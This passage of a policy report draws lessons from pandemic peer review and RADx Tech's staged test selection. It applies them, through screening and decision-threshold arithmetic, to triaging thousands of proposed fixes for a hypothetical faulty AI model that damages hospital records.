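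The same pattern appeared at the journals with the strictest standards. In *Following the science?*, Quinn, Burton and colleagues (2021) compared COVID-19 papers with other papers in four leading medical journals, *The BMJ*, *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, during the first wave. They judged that 33% of the 54 COVID-19 papers had a low risk of bias, meaning that the study's design was unlikely to have distorted its result, compared with 73% of the other papers. The typical COVID-19 paper had 96 participants, while the typical other paper had 815. Only 11% of the COVID-19 papers were randomised trials, compared with 53% of the rest, but the gap in quality remained after the team adjusted for study design and journal. The journals later retracted or seriously corrected seven of the COVID-19 papers and none of the others. Raters could hardly avoid noticing which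 papers were about COVID-19, which may have affected their scores but cannot explain the retractions.

Not everyone accepts that research got worse. *Estimating the effect of COVID-19 on trial design characteristics* criticises Jung and colleagues for not adjusting for other differences between the two groups, such as COVID-19 trials being at an earlier stage of development. Its own comparison suggests that pandemic trials may have been designed no worse than usual, and in some respects better. Both findings could be right, because Jung and colleagues mostly measured a different kind of research. Only three of the 539 COVID-19 papers they matched were randomised trials.

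It is harder to tell whether fast review caused any of the lower quality. Jung and colleagues gave a high score to 34% of the COVID-19 papers accepted in under 13 days, compared with 46% of those that took longer. Hasty review could explain the difference, but so could hasty research, because a team that rushes its study may also choose a journal that promises a quick decision.

### How much faster the journals became

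Ordinary journals sped up, though estimates of how much vary widely. According to Science, Daniel Hook and colleagues at the company Digital Science found that the average time from submission to acceptance for papers on COVID-19 and related topics fell from about 130 days in January 2020 to about 90 in July. Fraser and colleagues found that the median time from preprint to journal article was 68 days for COVID-19 and 116 for other subjects. Among the clinical papers that Jung and colleagues studied, the median time to acceptance was 13 days for COVID-19 papers and 110 for earlier ones.

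The 13-day figure overstates how fast the journals were. Jung and colleagues collected their papers in mid-May 2020, so their sample could not have included a paper that needed five months of review. Even so, many journals could reach a decision in two weeks if they gave a paper priority.

Much of the time publishers saved during the pandemic came from doing less work. Hindawi's staff immediately rejected letters and opinion pieces that its journals did not publish, so that the authors could try elsewhere. PLOS, another publisher, asked reviewers to consider carefully whether they needed to request more experiments. Several publishers rejected more COVID-19 papers without sending them to reviewers. These are sensible measures in an emergency, but the last one leaves the decision to an editor who may have spent only a few minutes on the paper.

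Publishing papers first and reviewing them afterwards made them available sooner but did not make the reviewing fast. The publisher F1000 puts an article online after basic checks and then publishes the reviews and the reviewers' names beside it. Waltman and colleagues found that 178 of F1000's 364 COVID-19 articles had passed review by the time they counted. Review typically took two to three months for those 178 articles.

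### Four experiments in rapid review

Other groups tried to change who reviewed papers and when. The table sets out how four of these experiments worked.

| Experiment | Who chose the papers | Who reviewed them | Time allowed | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Reviews: COVID-19 | Editors, with software that ranked new preprints | Usually two experts whom the editors approached | Days to weeks | Public reviews with a rating of the evidence |
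| COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative | Authors, by submitting to a member journal | Volunteers from a shared list, alongside the journal's usual reviewers | Five working days | Ordinary journal articles |
| Fast registered reports | Authors, by submitting a plan for a study | Volunteers who had signed up with the journal | One or two days for the first review | A promise to publish the finished study |
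| Outbreak Science PREreview | Anyone who wanted to review or request a review | Any researcher with a standard researcher ID | No fixed limit | Short public forms with combined answers |

#### Rapid Reviews: COVID-19

MIT Press launched this journal in August 2020 with editors at the University of California, Berkeley. Its publisher, its editor and the head of the foundation that funded it described how it worked in an article for SSIR, the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. Software from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory collected new preprints and suggested which to look at first. The editors and a network of scholars then chose among them, rather than waiting for authors to submit papers. Specialists in each field looked for suitable reviewers.

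Reviewers rated the evidence on a five-step scale: strong, reliable, potentially informative, not informative, or misleading. The rating depended on how closely the study's conclusions would match those of an ideal study on the same subject. Each step came with advice for decision-makers. For example, they should use "potentially informative" evidence only if they understood its weaknesses and had other evidence to support it. Such a rating is more useful to a minister than knowing that a journal has accepted a paper.

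The journal published some reviews quickly. In September 2020, Li-Meng Yan and others posted a preprint claiming that the virus had been engineered in a laboratory, and within weeks the journal published reviews that called it misleading. According to SSIR, it also published reviews of a large Brazilian antibody survey within days of the survey reaching the news, and reviews of work on reopening universities before most American universities began their autumn term. These reviews came out in time to be useful, but the examples don't show whether anyone changed a decision because of them.

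The journal had reviewed nearly 30 preprints about a month after its launch and about 150 by mid-2021, according to Science. That is fewer than one in 250 of the preprints on COVID-19. Choosing papers was easier than recruiting reviewers, since software could help with it. For every preprint, somebody had to find two qualified people and persuade them to drop other work.

#### The publishers' volunteer pool

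Meanwhile, many willing reviewers had almost nothing to do. The Royal Society's *Scholarly publishers work together to maximise efficiency during COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) announced the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative, which a group including the Royal Society, PLOS, Hindawi, PeerJ and eLife set up in April 2020. Journals kept asking the same few virologists to review nearly every paper, and the group wanted to spread the work. Volunteers promised to review a paper within five working days and agreed to let publishers share their names and reviews with one another. The Royal Society's *Peer review during the pandemic* (2021) reports that over 1,500 people signed up within a few days. The number later passed 2,000, from 110 countries.

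The journals hardly used the list. Greaves and Treadway (2020), in *Creating a rapid reviewer pool…..and trying to use it*, counted 119 invitations by October, when the list held about 1,800 names. A few months later, Hurst and Greaves (2021), in *COVID-19 Rapid Review cross-publisher initiative*, reported that 10% of the pool had been invited. *Speeding up peer review and manuscript publication during COVID19*, a poster by the organisers Greaves, Treadway and Caswell, states that 10% of the pool had received an invitation and that "out of those" 2% had submitted a report. Read literally, that is about four reports, but it is about 36 if the 2% refers to the whole pool.

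Editors wanted reviewers like these volunteers but found them in other ways. When Greaves and Treadway surveyed the volunteers, 47% of those who replied had reviewed or been asked to review COVID-19 papers outside the initiative, more than twice the share that a participating journal had approached. The replies suggest one reason was that the list gave too little detail about each person's expertise. An editor with a paper on antibody tests could not easily see which of the 1,800 volunteers had worked on such tests. Only about 15% of the volunteers answered the survey, so the percentages are rough.

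Sharing reviews between publishers failed, with no transfers recorded in the poster. If one journal rejected a paper, its reviews were supposed to go with it to the next journal so that nobody would need to start again. Hurst and Greaves asked authors about this and found that many preferred to submit afresh elsewhere. They also thought authors needed persuading that passing on a negative review could help them. An author whose paper has just been criticised has a reason to want new reviewers, so organisations in an AI emergency should not rely on the proposer to pass on an earlier rejection.

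#### Fast registered reports

The journal Royal Society Open Science tried reviewing studies before they took place. In a registered report, researchers submit their question and methods before they collect data. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. In March 2020 Chris Chambers, who edited these reports for the journal, asked scientists to join a list of reviewers who would assess COVID-19 plans within 24 to 48 hours, and hundreds signed up.

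Researchers can still act on an early review. If a reviewer notices that a study has no comparison group, the team can add one, but after the study the reviewer can only explain why the result is worthless. Early review also removes the temptation to drop a study when the result is dull.

But the research can still take years after its plan is quickly approved. *Comparing the prevalence of statistical reporting inconsistencies in COVID-19 preprints*, a registered report in the same journal, had its plan accepted in February 2021 and appeared in August 2023. This is less of a problem for the faulty AI model, because a test may take only an afternoon. It is worth spending twenty minutes to have a second engineer read the test plan, especially if the test ties up a system that other teams are waiting to use.

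#### Outbreak Science PREreview

PREreview, a non-profit platform, let any researcher review a preprint by answering twelve short questions with yes, no, not sure or not applicable. The site then combined all reviewers' answers for each preprint. As part of the publishers' initiative, PREreview also built a page where editors could find preprints that reviewers recommended for a journal, or that came with data and code.

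Saderi and Greaves, who worked on the project, wrote that the volunteers took part but the editors did not necessarily use their reviews. They asked editors why. Of the 31 who replied, over 40% said they would use such reviews to sort submissions, and another 35% said maybe. But 20 of them wanted to know a reviewer's field before trusting the review, and 17 wanted to know how senior the reviewer was. One worried that the reviewers were "a small and non random subset of the community." Editors also wanted reviewers to give their names and declare their interests, but PREreview allowed pseudonyms and, according to ASAPbio, an organisation that promotes preprints, did not ask for a declaration in each review.

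Preprint authors received more feedback than the public record suggests. *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis* (Pinfield and Waltman, 2022) presents a survey in which 53% of the preprint authors surveyed said they had received feedback, while Fraser and colleagues found public comments on only 16% of COVID-19 preprints. Much of the criticism probably reached authors by email, so it could improve the next version but not warn people reading the current one.

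#### A small pool that editors did use

By 2021 *Eurosurveillance*, the journal of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control, had been publishing short urgent papers for 25 years. Eurosurveillance's *Peer Review Week 2021* (2021) thanks by name the 90 experts who had reviewed these papers so far that year. The list is less than a twentieth the size of the publishers' pool, but everyone on it had reviewed something, and the editors already knew whom to ask about what. The volunteer pool shows that people willing to help are easy to find in an emergency, even within days, but it takes longer to learn who is good at what.

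### What reviewers could not see

The best-known failure of peer review in the pandemic involved two of the most respected medical journals. On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study that claimed to use the records of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals on six continents. It reported that patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were trying against COVID-19, were more likely to die. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose head co-wrote the study. Three days later the WHO suspended the hydroxychloroquine part of its international trial.

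Within days, readers found problems in the study, such as a count of deaths in Australia that was higher than the country had recorded at the time. By 28 May more than a hundred researchers had signed an open letter asking to see the data. Surgisphere refused to give the full records to independent auditors, citing its agreements with the hospitals. On 4 June the other three authors retracted the paper, writing in a notice quoted by SSIR that they "can no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources." *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a different paper based on Surgisphere's data the same day.

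The reviewers had seen a manuscript with plausible tables and a standard statistical analysis, but no patient records, which most of the authors hadn't seen either. A reviewer can check whether a conclusion follows from the data, but has to trust that the data exist. More careful reading might have caught the problem with the Australian deaths, but it could not have established whether the hospitals had sent Surgisphere anything.

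Preprint servers did no better. An earlier preprint using Surgisphere's data claimed that the antiparasitic drug ivermectin saved the lives of COVID-19 patients. It influenced treatment in parts of Latin America before its authors withdrew it. In both cases, the useful check was to ask for the records.

A day after the retractions, a large British platform trial reported that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths. Doctors who had stopped prescribing it because of *The Lancet*'s paper had therefore made a reasonable choice based on a worthless study. The trial could settle the question because its organisers had collected their own data.

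Reviewers of an AI diagnosis would often be in the same position. Suppose the developer of a faulty model reports that a customer's settings cause the harm and supplies a table of 400 logged sessions as evidence. An outside panel can check whether the table supports the claim, but not whether the developer left out sessions in which the harm occurred under other settings. To check that, somebody independent with access to the logs, such as an AI institute, would have to draw its own sample.

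### How often expert panels disagree

Reviewers who have all the information they need still disagree. The best measurements come from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, had two committees independently review 166 of the submitted papers, about a tenth. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of the papers, or 26%.

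NeurIPS rejects most papers, so two committees will agree on many of them by chance. If each had accepted the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%. The real committees did better than that, but not by much. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected more than half.

Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The conference had by then grown to more than five times its earlier size, and some people feared that its decisions had become more arbitrary. The result was nearly the same. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the conference had rerun the process.

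The committees agreed much more on what to reject. With an acceptance rate of about 23%, the 2021 figures imply that each committee would have accepted only about 15% of the papers the other rejected. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern in citations of the 2014 submissions. Rejected papers with higher reviewer scores tended to receive more citations, but scores did not predict citations among accepted papers, so reviewers could recognise weak papers but could not reliably rank the good ones.

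Beygelzimer and colleagues also concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary choices. So if a team has time to test only five of 5,000 proposals, two equally expert panels would probably pick largely different sets. The team would do better to have reviewers remove the clearly hopeless proposals and then choose among the rest on some other basis, such as how quickly each can be tested.

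Two panels can also review the same proposals in parallel, and the team can keep any that either panel likes. At NeurIPS in 2021, this would have raised the share of papers kept from about 23% to 34%. The team would be less likely to lose a good idea just because one panel disliked it, but it would have about 50% more proposals to test.

Engineers who examine the same logs may agree about a proposed fix more often than NeurIPS reviewers agreed about papers, because whether a fix stops the harm is a factual question. The NeurIPS committees judged whether papers were new and interesting as well as correct, and opinions differ more about interest than about correctness. However, the reviewers had weeks to read each paper, and nobody was being harmed while they read.

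### Using reviewers in an AI emergency

Some of what people tried in the pandemic would work in an AI emergency with little change, such as keeping a pool of reviewers whose names, skills and interests the organisers know. In the case of the faulty model, the developer might need someone by the evening who understands how hospital record systems handle permissions. A list of 2,000 willing people would not help if it left out who has that knowledge. It would also help to give each person on the list a small task in ordinary times, because editors preferred reviewers whose work they had already seen, and engineers probably would too.

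Ratings like those of Rapid Reviews: COVID-19 would also be useful. A reviewer could rate a diagnosis as strong enough to act on, worth testing, too vague to use or misleading, and give the reason in two or three sentences. The developer, the ministry and the AI institute could then use the same review instead of each finding its own experts. If a diagnosis reveals how to trigger the harm, the rating and reasons can still circulate within a closed group. When two reviewers disagree, the group should see both ratings, because an average of "strong" and "misleading" would look like a lukewarm view that neither reviewer holds.

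The label "peer-reviewed" alone is much less informative. In the pandemic it covered both the dexamethasone trial and the Surgisphere study. It meant that a few qualified people had read a manuscript and found no fatal flaw, often without seeing the data and sometimes within a few days. That is a good reason to take a proposal seriously, but weak evidence that a fix will work. The hospital engineer's suggestion to remove the model's permission to change patient records might pass any panel and still fail, because the model can reach the same records through another tool. The team can find that out by testing the fix in a copy of the hospital's system, probably before a panel has finished reading the proposal.

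## The arithmetic of screening against a deadline

A screen's sensitivity is the share of useful proposals that it lets through, and its specificity is the share of useless ones that it rejects. The people who receive the surviving proposals also need to know the share of those that are useful, which doctors call the positive predictive value. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, argues that predictive values are more informative than sensitivity and specificity for anyone doing the screening.

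This share depends on the base rate as well as on the screen. Useful proposals that pass make up a fraction of all submissions equal to the base rate times the sensitivity. Useless proposals that pass make up a fraction equal to (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). The share of passed proposals that are useful is therefore:

(base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

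### From 5,000 proposals to sixteen

Suppose that 5 of the 5,000 proposals about the faulty model are useful, a base rate of 0.1%. This is close to the share of the public's oil-spill ideas that BP's team recommended. Somebody reads each proposal for ten minutes and judges it with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. Four of the five useful proposals pass, but so do about 250 of the 4,995 useless ones. Only 1.6% of the 254 proposals that pass are useful.

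Each remaining proposal then gets a three-hour review with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. This leaves about 16 proposals, of which 3.6 (22%) are useful on average.

Forty people working ten hours a day would need about two days for the ten-minute reads and nearly two more for the long reviews. Giving all 5,000 proposals the long review would take them 37.5 days. It would keep 4.5 useful proposals instead of 3.6, but it would also let through about 250 useless ones, because each proposal would be checked only once.

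All four accuracy figures are assumptions, since nobody has measured how well engineers sort proposals in an AI emergency. The table shows what happens when some of these figures change.

| Assumption | Sent to long review | Days of long review | Left at the end | Useful among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 254 | 1.9 | 16 | 3.6 |
| First screen has specificity 0.99 | 54 | 0.4 | 6 | 3.6 |
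| First screen is lenient (sensitivity 0.95, specificity 0.80) | 1,004 | 7.5 | 54 | 4.3 |
| First screen has sensitivity 0.5 | 252 | 1.9 | 15 | 2.3 |
| 110 of the 5,000 are useful | 333 | 2.5 | 91 | 79 |

The second-stage workload depends almost entirely on the first screen's specificity. If the first screen lost half the useful proposals, it would still send on nearly the same number in total, so the second-stage reviewers would notice nothing wrong.

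Real screens can be far worse than these. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites an experimental journal founded by AI agents, where referees who saw only the text flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts but also 10 of 16 corrected ones. If they had rejected every draft they flagged, their sensitivity would have been about 0.38 and their specificity 0.69. Such a screen would pass nearly 1,600 of the 5,000 proposals, including about two useful ones, which is only slightly better than picking 1,600 at random.

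Having more people read each proposal can make up for some of the inaccuracy of quick reads. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) simulates a scheme in which twenty people each sort a short summary of every paper before the full reviews. Even when each quick sort was three times as noisy as a full review, the scheme accepted 85.8% of papers that ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. However, good papers are much more common in that simulation than good proposals are likely to be here. Reading each of 5,000 proposals twenty times, at ten minutes per read, would also take forty people about six weeks.

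How much a false reject matters depends on whether the useful proposals can replace one another. On the original figures, each useful proposal has a 72% chance of surviving both stages. If any one of the five would end the emergency, screening does serious harm only by rejecting all five, and the chance of that is about 0.2%. If only one proposal is useful, the chance of rejecting it is 28%.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

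The figure of 16 assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, give the limits on combined specificity when they do not. If a proposal has to pass both stages, the combined specificity is at least that of the better stage, but it may be no higher. In the example, independent stages have a combined specificity of 0.9975. If every useless proposal that passes the first stage also passes the second, the combined specificity stays at 0.95, and two days of long reviews remove none of the 250 useless proposals left after the first stage.

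Medical tests show how large the effect can be. In *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,309 patients who took the same bowel-cancer test twice. The first test wrongly flagged 129 people without cancer. The second wrongly flagged 63 of those 129. If the errors had been independent, it would have flagged about 11 of them. The first test also missed one of the ten cancers, and the second missed the same one. If the two stages of the example shared false accepts to the same degree, about 126 useless proposals would reach the end instead of 12.

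Using a different test helps only if it fails on different cases. In data on nine rapid antibody tests, Böttcher and colleagues found that an infected person who tested positive on one was on average about 40% more likely to test positive on another. The tests tended to catch and miss the same people.

Two engineers who read only the text of a proposal could both fall for a confident explanation. It would be better for one to judge the argument and the other to check it against the model's logs without knowing the first engineer's opinion.

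A second stage can't recover anything the first rejected. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, an article on testing for neglected tropical diseases, describes the usual solution in public health. Programmes such as HIV testing start with a highly sensitive test and reserve a more specific, often more expensive one for people who test positive. The team with the faulty model may not have time for this. According to the table, a lenient first screen would keep 0.7 more useful proposals on average but add more than five days of reviewing.

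### What grouping duplicates saves

Suppose the 5,000 proposals contain only 1,000 different ideas, the five useful proposals each contain a different one, and a clerk can group a proposal with others that share its idea in one minute. Grouping takes 83 hours, and reading one proposal from each group for ten minutes takes another 167. About 54 ideas go on to the long review, which takes 161 hours. The forty people finish in about one day instead of four, and about six ideas remain, of which 3.6 on average are useful.

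Grouping duplicates makes the screen more likely to reject a good idea, because readers see fewer copies of it. If five people independently suggest the right fix and somebody reads each message separately, the chance that the ten-minute screen rejects all five is about 1 in 3,000. If the clerk groups them and somebody reads only one, the chance of rejection is 1 in 5. Giving every group a second reader would take another 167 hours, less than a third of the time grouping saves at the first stage. The clerk should also choose the clearest version in each group and keep any details that only one sender supplied.

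### Queues and busy reviewers

If the 5,000 proposals arrive evenly over three days, reviewers receive about 1,670 a day. Every proposal gets a ten-minute read and one in twenty gets another three hours, for an average of about 19 minutes each. At that pace, forty people can review about 1,250 a day. The backlog therefore grows by just over 400 proposals a day for as long as they keep arriving at this rate, and by the end of the third day it amounts to one more day's work.

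Queues also form when reviewers can keep up on average, because arrivals bunch together. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to offices where people check the work of AI tools:

average wait = [ρ ÷ (1 − ρ)] × [(1 + c²) ÷ 2] × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the reviewers' capacity in use, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). As ρ approaches 1, the first term rises steeply. For example, if the team's only specialist in hospital record systems spends exactly three hours on each proposal and is busy half the time, a proposal waits 1.5 working hours on average before its review starts. The average wait is 6 hours when the specialist is busy 80% of the time, 13.5 hours at 90%, and 28.5 hours, or nearly three working days, at 95%. These are long-run averages, so waits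 have less time to build up in a short emergency that starts with an empty queue, but a news report that brings in fifty proposals in an hour makes them longer.

Waits are much shorter with a large team of interchangeable reviewers, because somebody is always about to finish. Bartolucci and Vivo therefore measure capacity by the scarcest reviewers, not by the number of staff. A developer could have forty people reading proposals and still lose days waiting for one specialist. Leaving some of that specialist's time unscheduled makes sense, even though it looks wasteful when everyone else is busy.

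Variation in review times also lengthens the wait. If the same people do the ten-minute reads and the three-hour reviews from a single queue, proposals wait about five times as long as they would if each took 19 minutes. Giving the two jobs to different people would keep the quick reads from waiting behind the long reviews.

Pressure may also make the reviews less careful. Bartolucci and Vivo modelled a reviewer who checks an AI tool's draft only if the risk of an error is high enough to justify delaying everything else in the queue. In one of their calculations, risky drafts became more common and the queue grew, so the reviewer raised the threshold for checking a draft from about an 11% risk of error to 33%. This was a sensible response to the queue, but it let more errors through just when there were more of them. An AI emergency would probably have the same effect, so the accuracy a team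 measures in a calm exercise may be higher than it would achieve in an emergency.

### When a proposal is good enough to act on

A team does not need to be sure that a fix will work before trying it. Let B be the net benefit of a fix that works, C the net cost of one that does not, and p the probability that it works. Trying the fix gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the rule:

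act when p is greater than C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose restoring the model's previous version would prevent £9 million of damage if it worked and cause £1 million of disruption if it did not. The threshold for trying it is then a 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%, chance of success. A proposal that has passed only the ten-minute read has a 1.6% chance of being useful, which is too low. One that has passed both stages has a 22% chance, so the team could reasonably try it even though it will probably fail.

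The rule comes from medicine, where doctors often have to treat patients before they are certain of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write it in the equivalent form 1 ÷ (1 + B/H), with H, for harm, in place of C. They also allow for people who weigh the harm of a treatment differently from the harm of the disease. A minister who minds disruption from a failed fix twice as much as equal damage from the fault should double C. This raises the threshold to 18%, which the 22% proposal still passes.

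### When another check is worth the wait

More evidence is worth having only if it could change the decision. Suppose that the team could test the 22% proposal in a copy of a hospital's system, and that this test is as accurate as the long review but makes different mistakes. The calculation has two parts:

- Acting at once is worth 0.22 × £9 million − 0.78 × £1 million, or £1.2 million on average.
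- Testing first, and acting only if the fix passes, is worth 0.22 × 0.9 × £9 million − 0.78 × 0.05 × £1 million, or about £1.74 million before counting the delay.

The test is therefore worth about £540,000. The team should test first if waiting for the result costs less than that, and act now if it costs more.

Pauker and Kassirer worked out the general version for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). It has two probability thresholds. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower one, and should treat without testing above the upper one. The test is worth doing only between the two. If the delay costs £200,000 in the example, the team should test proposals with a probability between about 3% and 41%. At £500,000 the range shrinks to 7% to 24%. Above about £765,000 it disappears, and the team should act on any proposal over 10% without testing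 it.

Information also loses value as an emergency goes on. In *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information*, Shea, Tildesley and colleagues (2014) modelled a future British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in which planners choose which farms to cull without knowing how far the infection tends to spread. Learning this before acting would save an average of £45.9 million out of an expected cost of £696 million. Learning it a month into the outbreak would achieve only 1.7% of that saving. The delay mattered less when the planners were less sure at the start. If they thought all three possible patterns of spread equally likely, learning the answer before acting would save £61.2 million, and learning it after a month would still save about a third of that.

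Waiting can be right, however. Thompson, Gilligan and Cunniffe (2018), in *Control fast or control smart*, simulated a livestock disease spreading among 1,000 farms and found that the average cost was lowest when vaccination began after 40 days. By then some outbreaks had died out, and planners could better estimate the spread of the rest and vaccinate a more suitable number of farms. But the faulty model will not correct itself the way a small outbreak might die out. Thompson and colleagues also assumed that planners could vaccinate only once and that vaccinating a farm cost 80% as much as losing it to disease, which made a hasty decision costly and irreversible.

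### Fixes that can be undone

A team that can reverse a failed fix quickly has much less to lose by trying it. If the previous version fails to stop the harm and the team can return to the current one within an hour, C might be £100,000 instead of £1 million, which would lower the threshold from 10% to 1.1%. On these figures, a proposal that has passed only the ten-minute read is worth trying.

*Anticipating future learning affects current control decisions* examines a similar choice for a vaccine of unknown effectiveness. When planners took into account that they could stop a failing campaign, the expected cost of starting it at once fell significantly. Being able to change course also affects which action to take first. In the version of the foot-and-mouth model with three equally likely patterns, planners who could never change course did best to cull neighbouring farms from the start.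 Planners who could change after a month did best to start by culling only infected farms and those with dangerous contacts, since they could cull more later.

This favours the hospital engineer's proposal to remove the faulty model's permission to change patient records. The hospital can restore the permission in minutes, and staff can enter the records by hand in the meantime. Retraining the model might be as likely to work but would be much harder to undo.

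Undoing a fix doesn't necessarily undo its effects. If the previous version deletes records during its hour of use, those records may be gone, and C has to include that loss. A fix from an attacker could copy confidential data in its hour, and reversing the fix wouldn't undo that. The team also has to notice that a fix has failed. A model that does harm only occasionally may behave well for an hour by luck, so a short trial could look like a success. Although each of the 254 survivors of the first screen is worth trying alone, the team can't try them all, because at an hour each they would take more than ten days, during which the harm continues.

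### Where the numbers are weak

The 22% figure depends on guesses for the base rate and four accuracies, and it averages over 16 proposals that an expert may not consider equally likely. A team can improve these figures a little as it works, for example by giving a random sample of rejected proposals a second, longer read. If a sample of 100 contains one that should have passed, the first screen is rejecting far more useful proposals than assumed in the calculation. But when only one proposal in a thousand is useful, finding none in the sample is weak evidence that the screen is working.

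People will also disagree about B and C. Medicine has had the threshold rule for decades without settling this, and Djulbegovic and colleagues note that doctors have not used the rule widely. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine the treatment threshold, which varies with the patient's condition and with how individual doctors weigh the risks. In an AI emergency, the costs and benefits also go to different people. The developer loses revenue from a restriction that protects a hospital's patients, and its estimate of C may reflect that. There is also no agreed way to value some of the harms.

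The rule can still help when the estimates are rough. If one adviser puts the benefit of restoring the previous version at £5 million and another at £20 million, with C at £1 million, the threshold is 17% for the first adviser and 5% for the second. A proposal with a 22% chance is above both thresholds, so they don't need to settle their disagreement before the team acts. If the proposal had a 10% chance, they would need to settle it, but the team would at least know which disagreement to spend its time on.

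The calculation also treats each proposal separately, although some may work only in combination. If the model can reach patient records through another tool, removing its permission to change them will not stop the harm, and neither will disabling that tool while the permission remains. Even a perfect screen would reject both proposals if it tested each alone, though together they would stop the harm. The team can't check every combination, since even the 254 proposals that passed the first screen form more than 32,000 pairs. It can ask reviewers to record how each proposal failed, so that an engineer who sees "the model used another tool instead" can look for a second proposal that disables that tool.

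## Staged selection and shared testing

Staged selection puts proposals through a series of checks, each slower and stricter than the last, as BP's responders did with ideas for dealing with the oil. The best-documented case from the pandemic is RADx Tech, an American programme to develop COVID-19 tests. But a panel can only predict what will work, so medical researchers also needed a way to test many treatments fairly at the same time. In Britain they used a single large trial called RECOVERY.

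### How RADx Tech chose COVID-19 tests

In April 2020 Americans took fewer than 8 million COVID-19 tests, and nobody could buy one to use at home. Congress provided $1.5 billion for better testing on 24 April, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, opened its RADx programme five days later, according to the agency's account, *NIH's RADx Initiative*. The programme could start so soon because it used an existing network of medical-technology centres.

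Reviewing an application for this kind of work normally takes four to six months. Tessier, Dempsey and colleagues (2021), in *RADx Tech Viability and Steering Panels*, describe how the programme they helped to run shortened the review. The form asked for a description of the test, early data, the main risks and a rough budget, but not a final plan. Applicants still reported spending 53 hours on it on average. Collins, Collins and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of CoLab and GAITS in Enabling the RADx Tech Program*, count more than 2,800 applications started and about 700 completed, so about three quarters were never reviewed.

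The completed applications went to a viability panel of eight people: four with business and technical experience, two doctors and two NIH managers. All eight read every application, whereas on an ordinary grant panel two or three members read each one closely and the others rely on their account. The panel could therefore compare each proposal with all the others, and an applicant's chances did not depend on which reviewer they got. Members recorded their recommendations separately before they met. They could change them afterwards, but the organisers encouraged anyone who still disagreed to leave the disagreement on record for NIH.

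Besides accepting or rejecting an application, the panel could ask a specialist about a particular point, pass the application to another funder, or return it with questions. Applicants who answered the questions usually got a second review within 48 hours.

About one application in five went on to a "deep dive". CIMIT, the Boston consortium that coordinated the programme, explains in *The RADx Tech Process* that a team of two people with long careers in medical technology and two recent engineering graduates worked with each applicant for a week to ten days. Dempsey, Tessier and colleagues (2021), in *The RADx Tech Deep Dive and Work Package 1 Process*, put the effort at 60 to 100 hours. Team members might tour the premises by video, question the sales and manufacturing staff as well as the scientists, or have a third party repeat the key experiments. The team often found that applicants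 had greatly overestimated their progress. The programme ended one project after learning that the company had misrepresented its data several times. Dempsey and colleagues think the project could have continued for months or years under an ordinary grant.

The deep-dive team also tried to improve the proposal. It might find a regulatory adviser for a small company, or suggest paying for a new production line at a large one. Tessier and colleagues call this approach "assess, improve, and then select".

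The team leader then presented the results to a steering panel of nineteen, which included the eight members of the viability panel. The applicant did not attend, and the deep-dive team had no vote. Because the team wrote the presentation, the panel did not have to guess what an applicant had hidden behind polished prose. The team also had little reason to defend a weak project, because its members moved to another if theirs closed.

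Projects that NIH approved entered a risk-reduction phase of about a month, typically with a budget of $1 million to $5 million. The programme independently checked each test's accuracy and helped the applicant plan how to manufacture the test. NIH paid only for completed work and could stop a project that missed its milestones. Projects that passed this phase received money for clinical studies and manufacturing.

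### How many got through

The published counts look inconsistent, mainly because they cover different dates. DiMeo, Afamefuna and colleagues (2021), in *Biomedical Engineering Professional Skills Development*, give the counts as of January 2021, and Tessier and colleagues give them as of that spring. NIH gave new totals in 2022, after a second call for applications, and in *RADx Tech* (2024), after a third.

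| Date of count | Calls covered | Complete applications | Deep dives | Risk-reduction phase | Manufacturing phase | US authorisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 1 | no figure | 137 | 47 | 30 | no figure |
| Spring 2021 | 1 | 703 | 138 | 60 in either phase | no separate figure | no figure |
| 2022 | 2 | 824 | no figure | 47 | 50 | 44 |
| March 2024 | 3 | 1,042 | 242 | 68 | 50 | 55 |

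Some projects were advanced enough to skip the risk-reduction phase. Dempsey and colleagues put these at 9% of the deep dives, or about a dozen. Adding the other 47 gives roughly the 60 that Tessier and colleagues count. The second call took only products that were nearly ready, which probably explains why more projects had reached manufacturing by 2022 than had been through risk reduction. About 6% of the 824 complete applications in the first two calls led to money for manufacture.

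The first authorised test came within ten weeks of the launch, and the first home test in December 2020. By April 2023, NIH credited the programme with adding capacity for 7.8 billion tests and related products. Applicants ranged from two-person start-ups to multi-billion-dollar companies. Some would presumably have sold tests without help, so the programme cannot have caused all of the added capacity.

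The steering panel rejected or redirected 56% of the projects after their deep dives, which shows that the viability panel had passed many weak tests. These counts don't show how many good tests the viability panel turned away.

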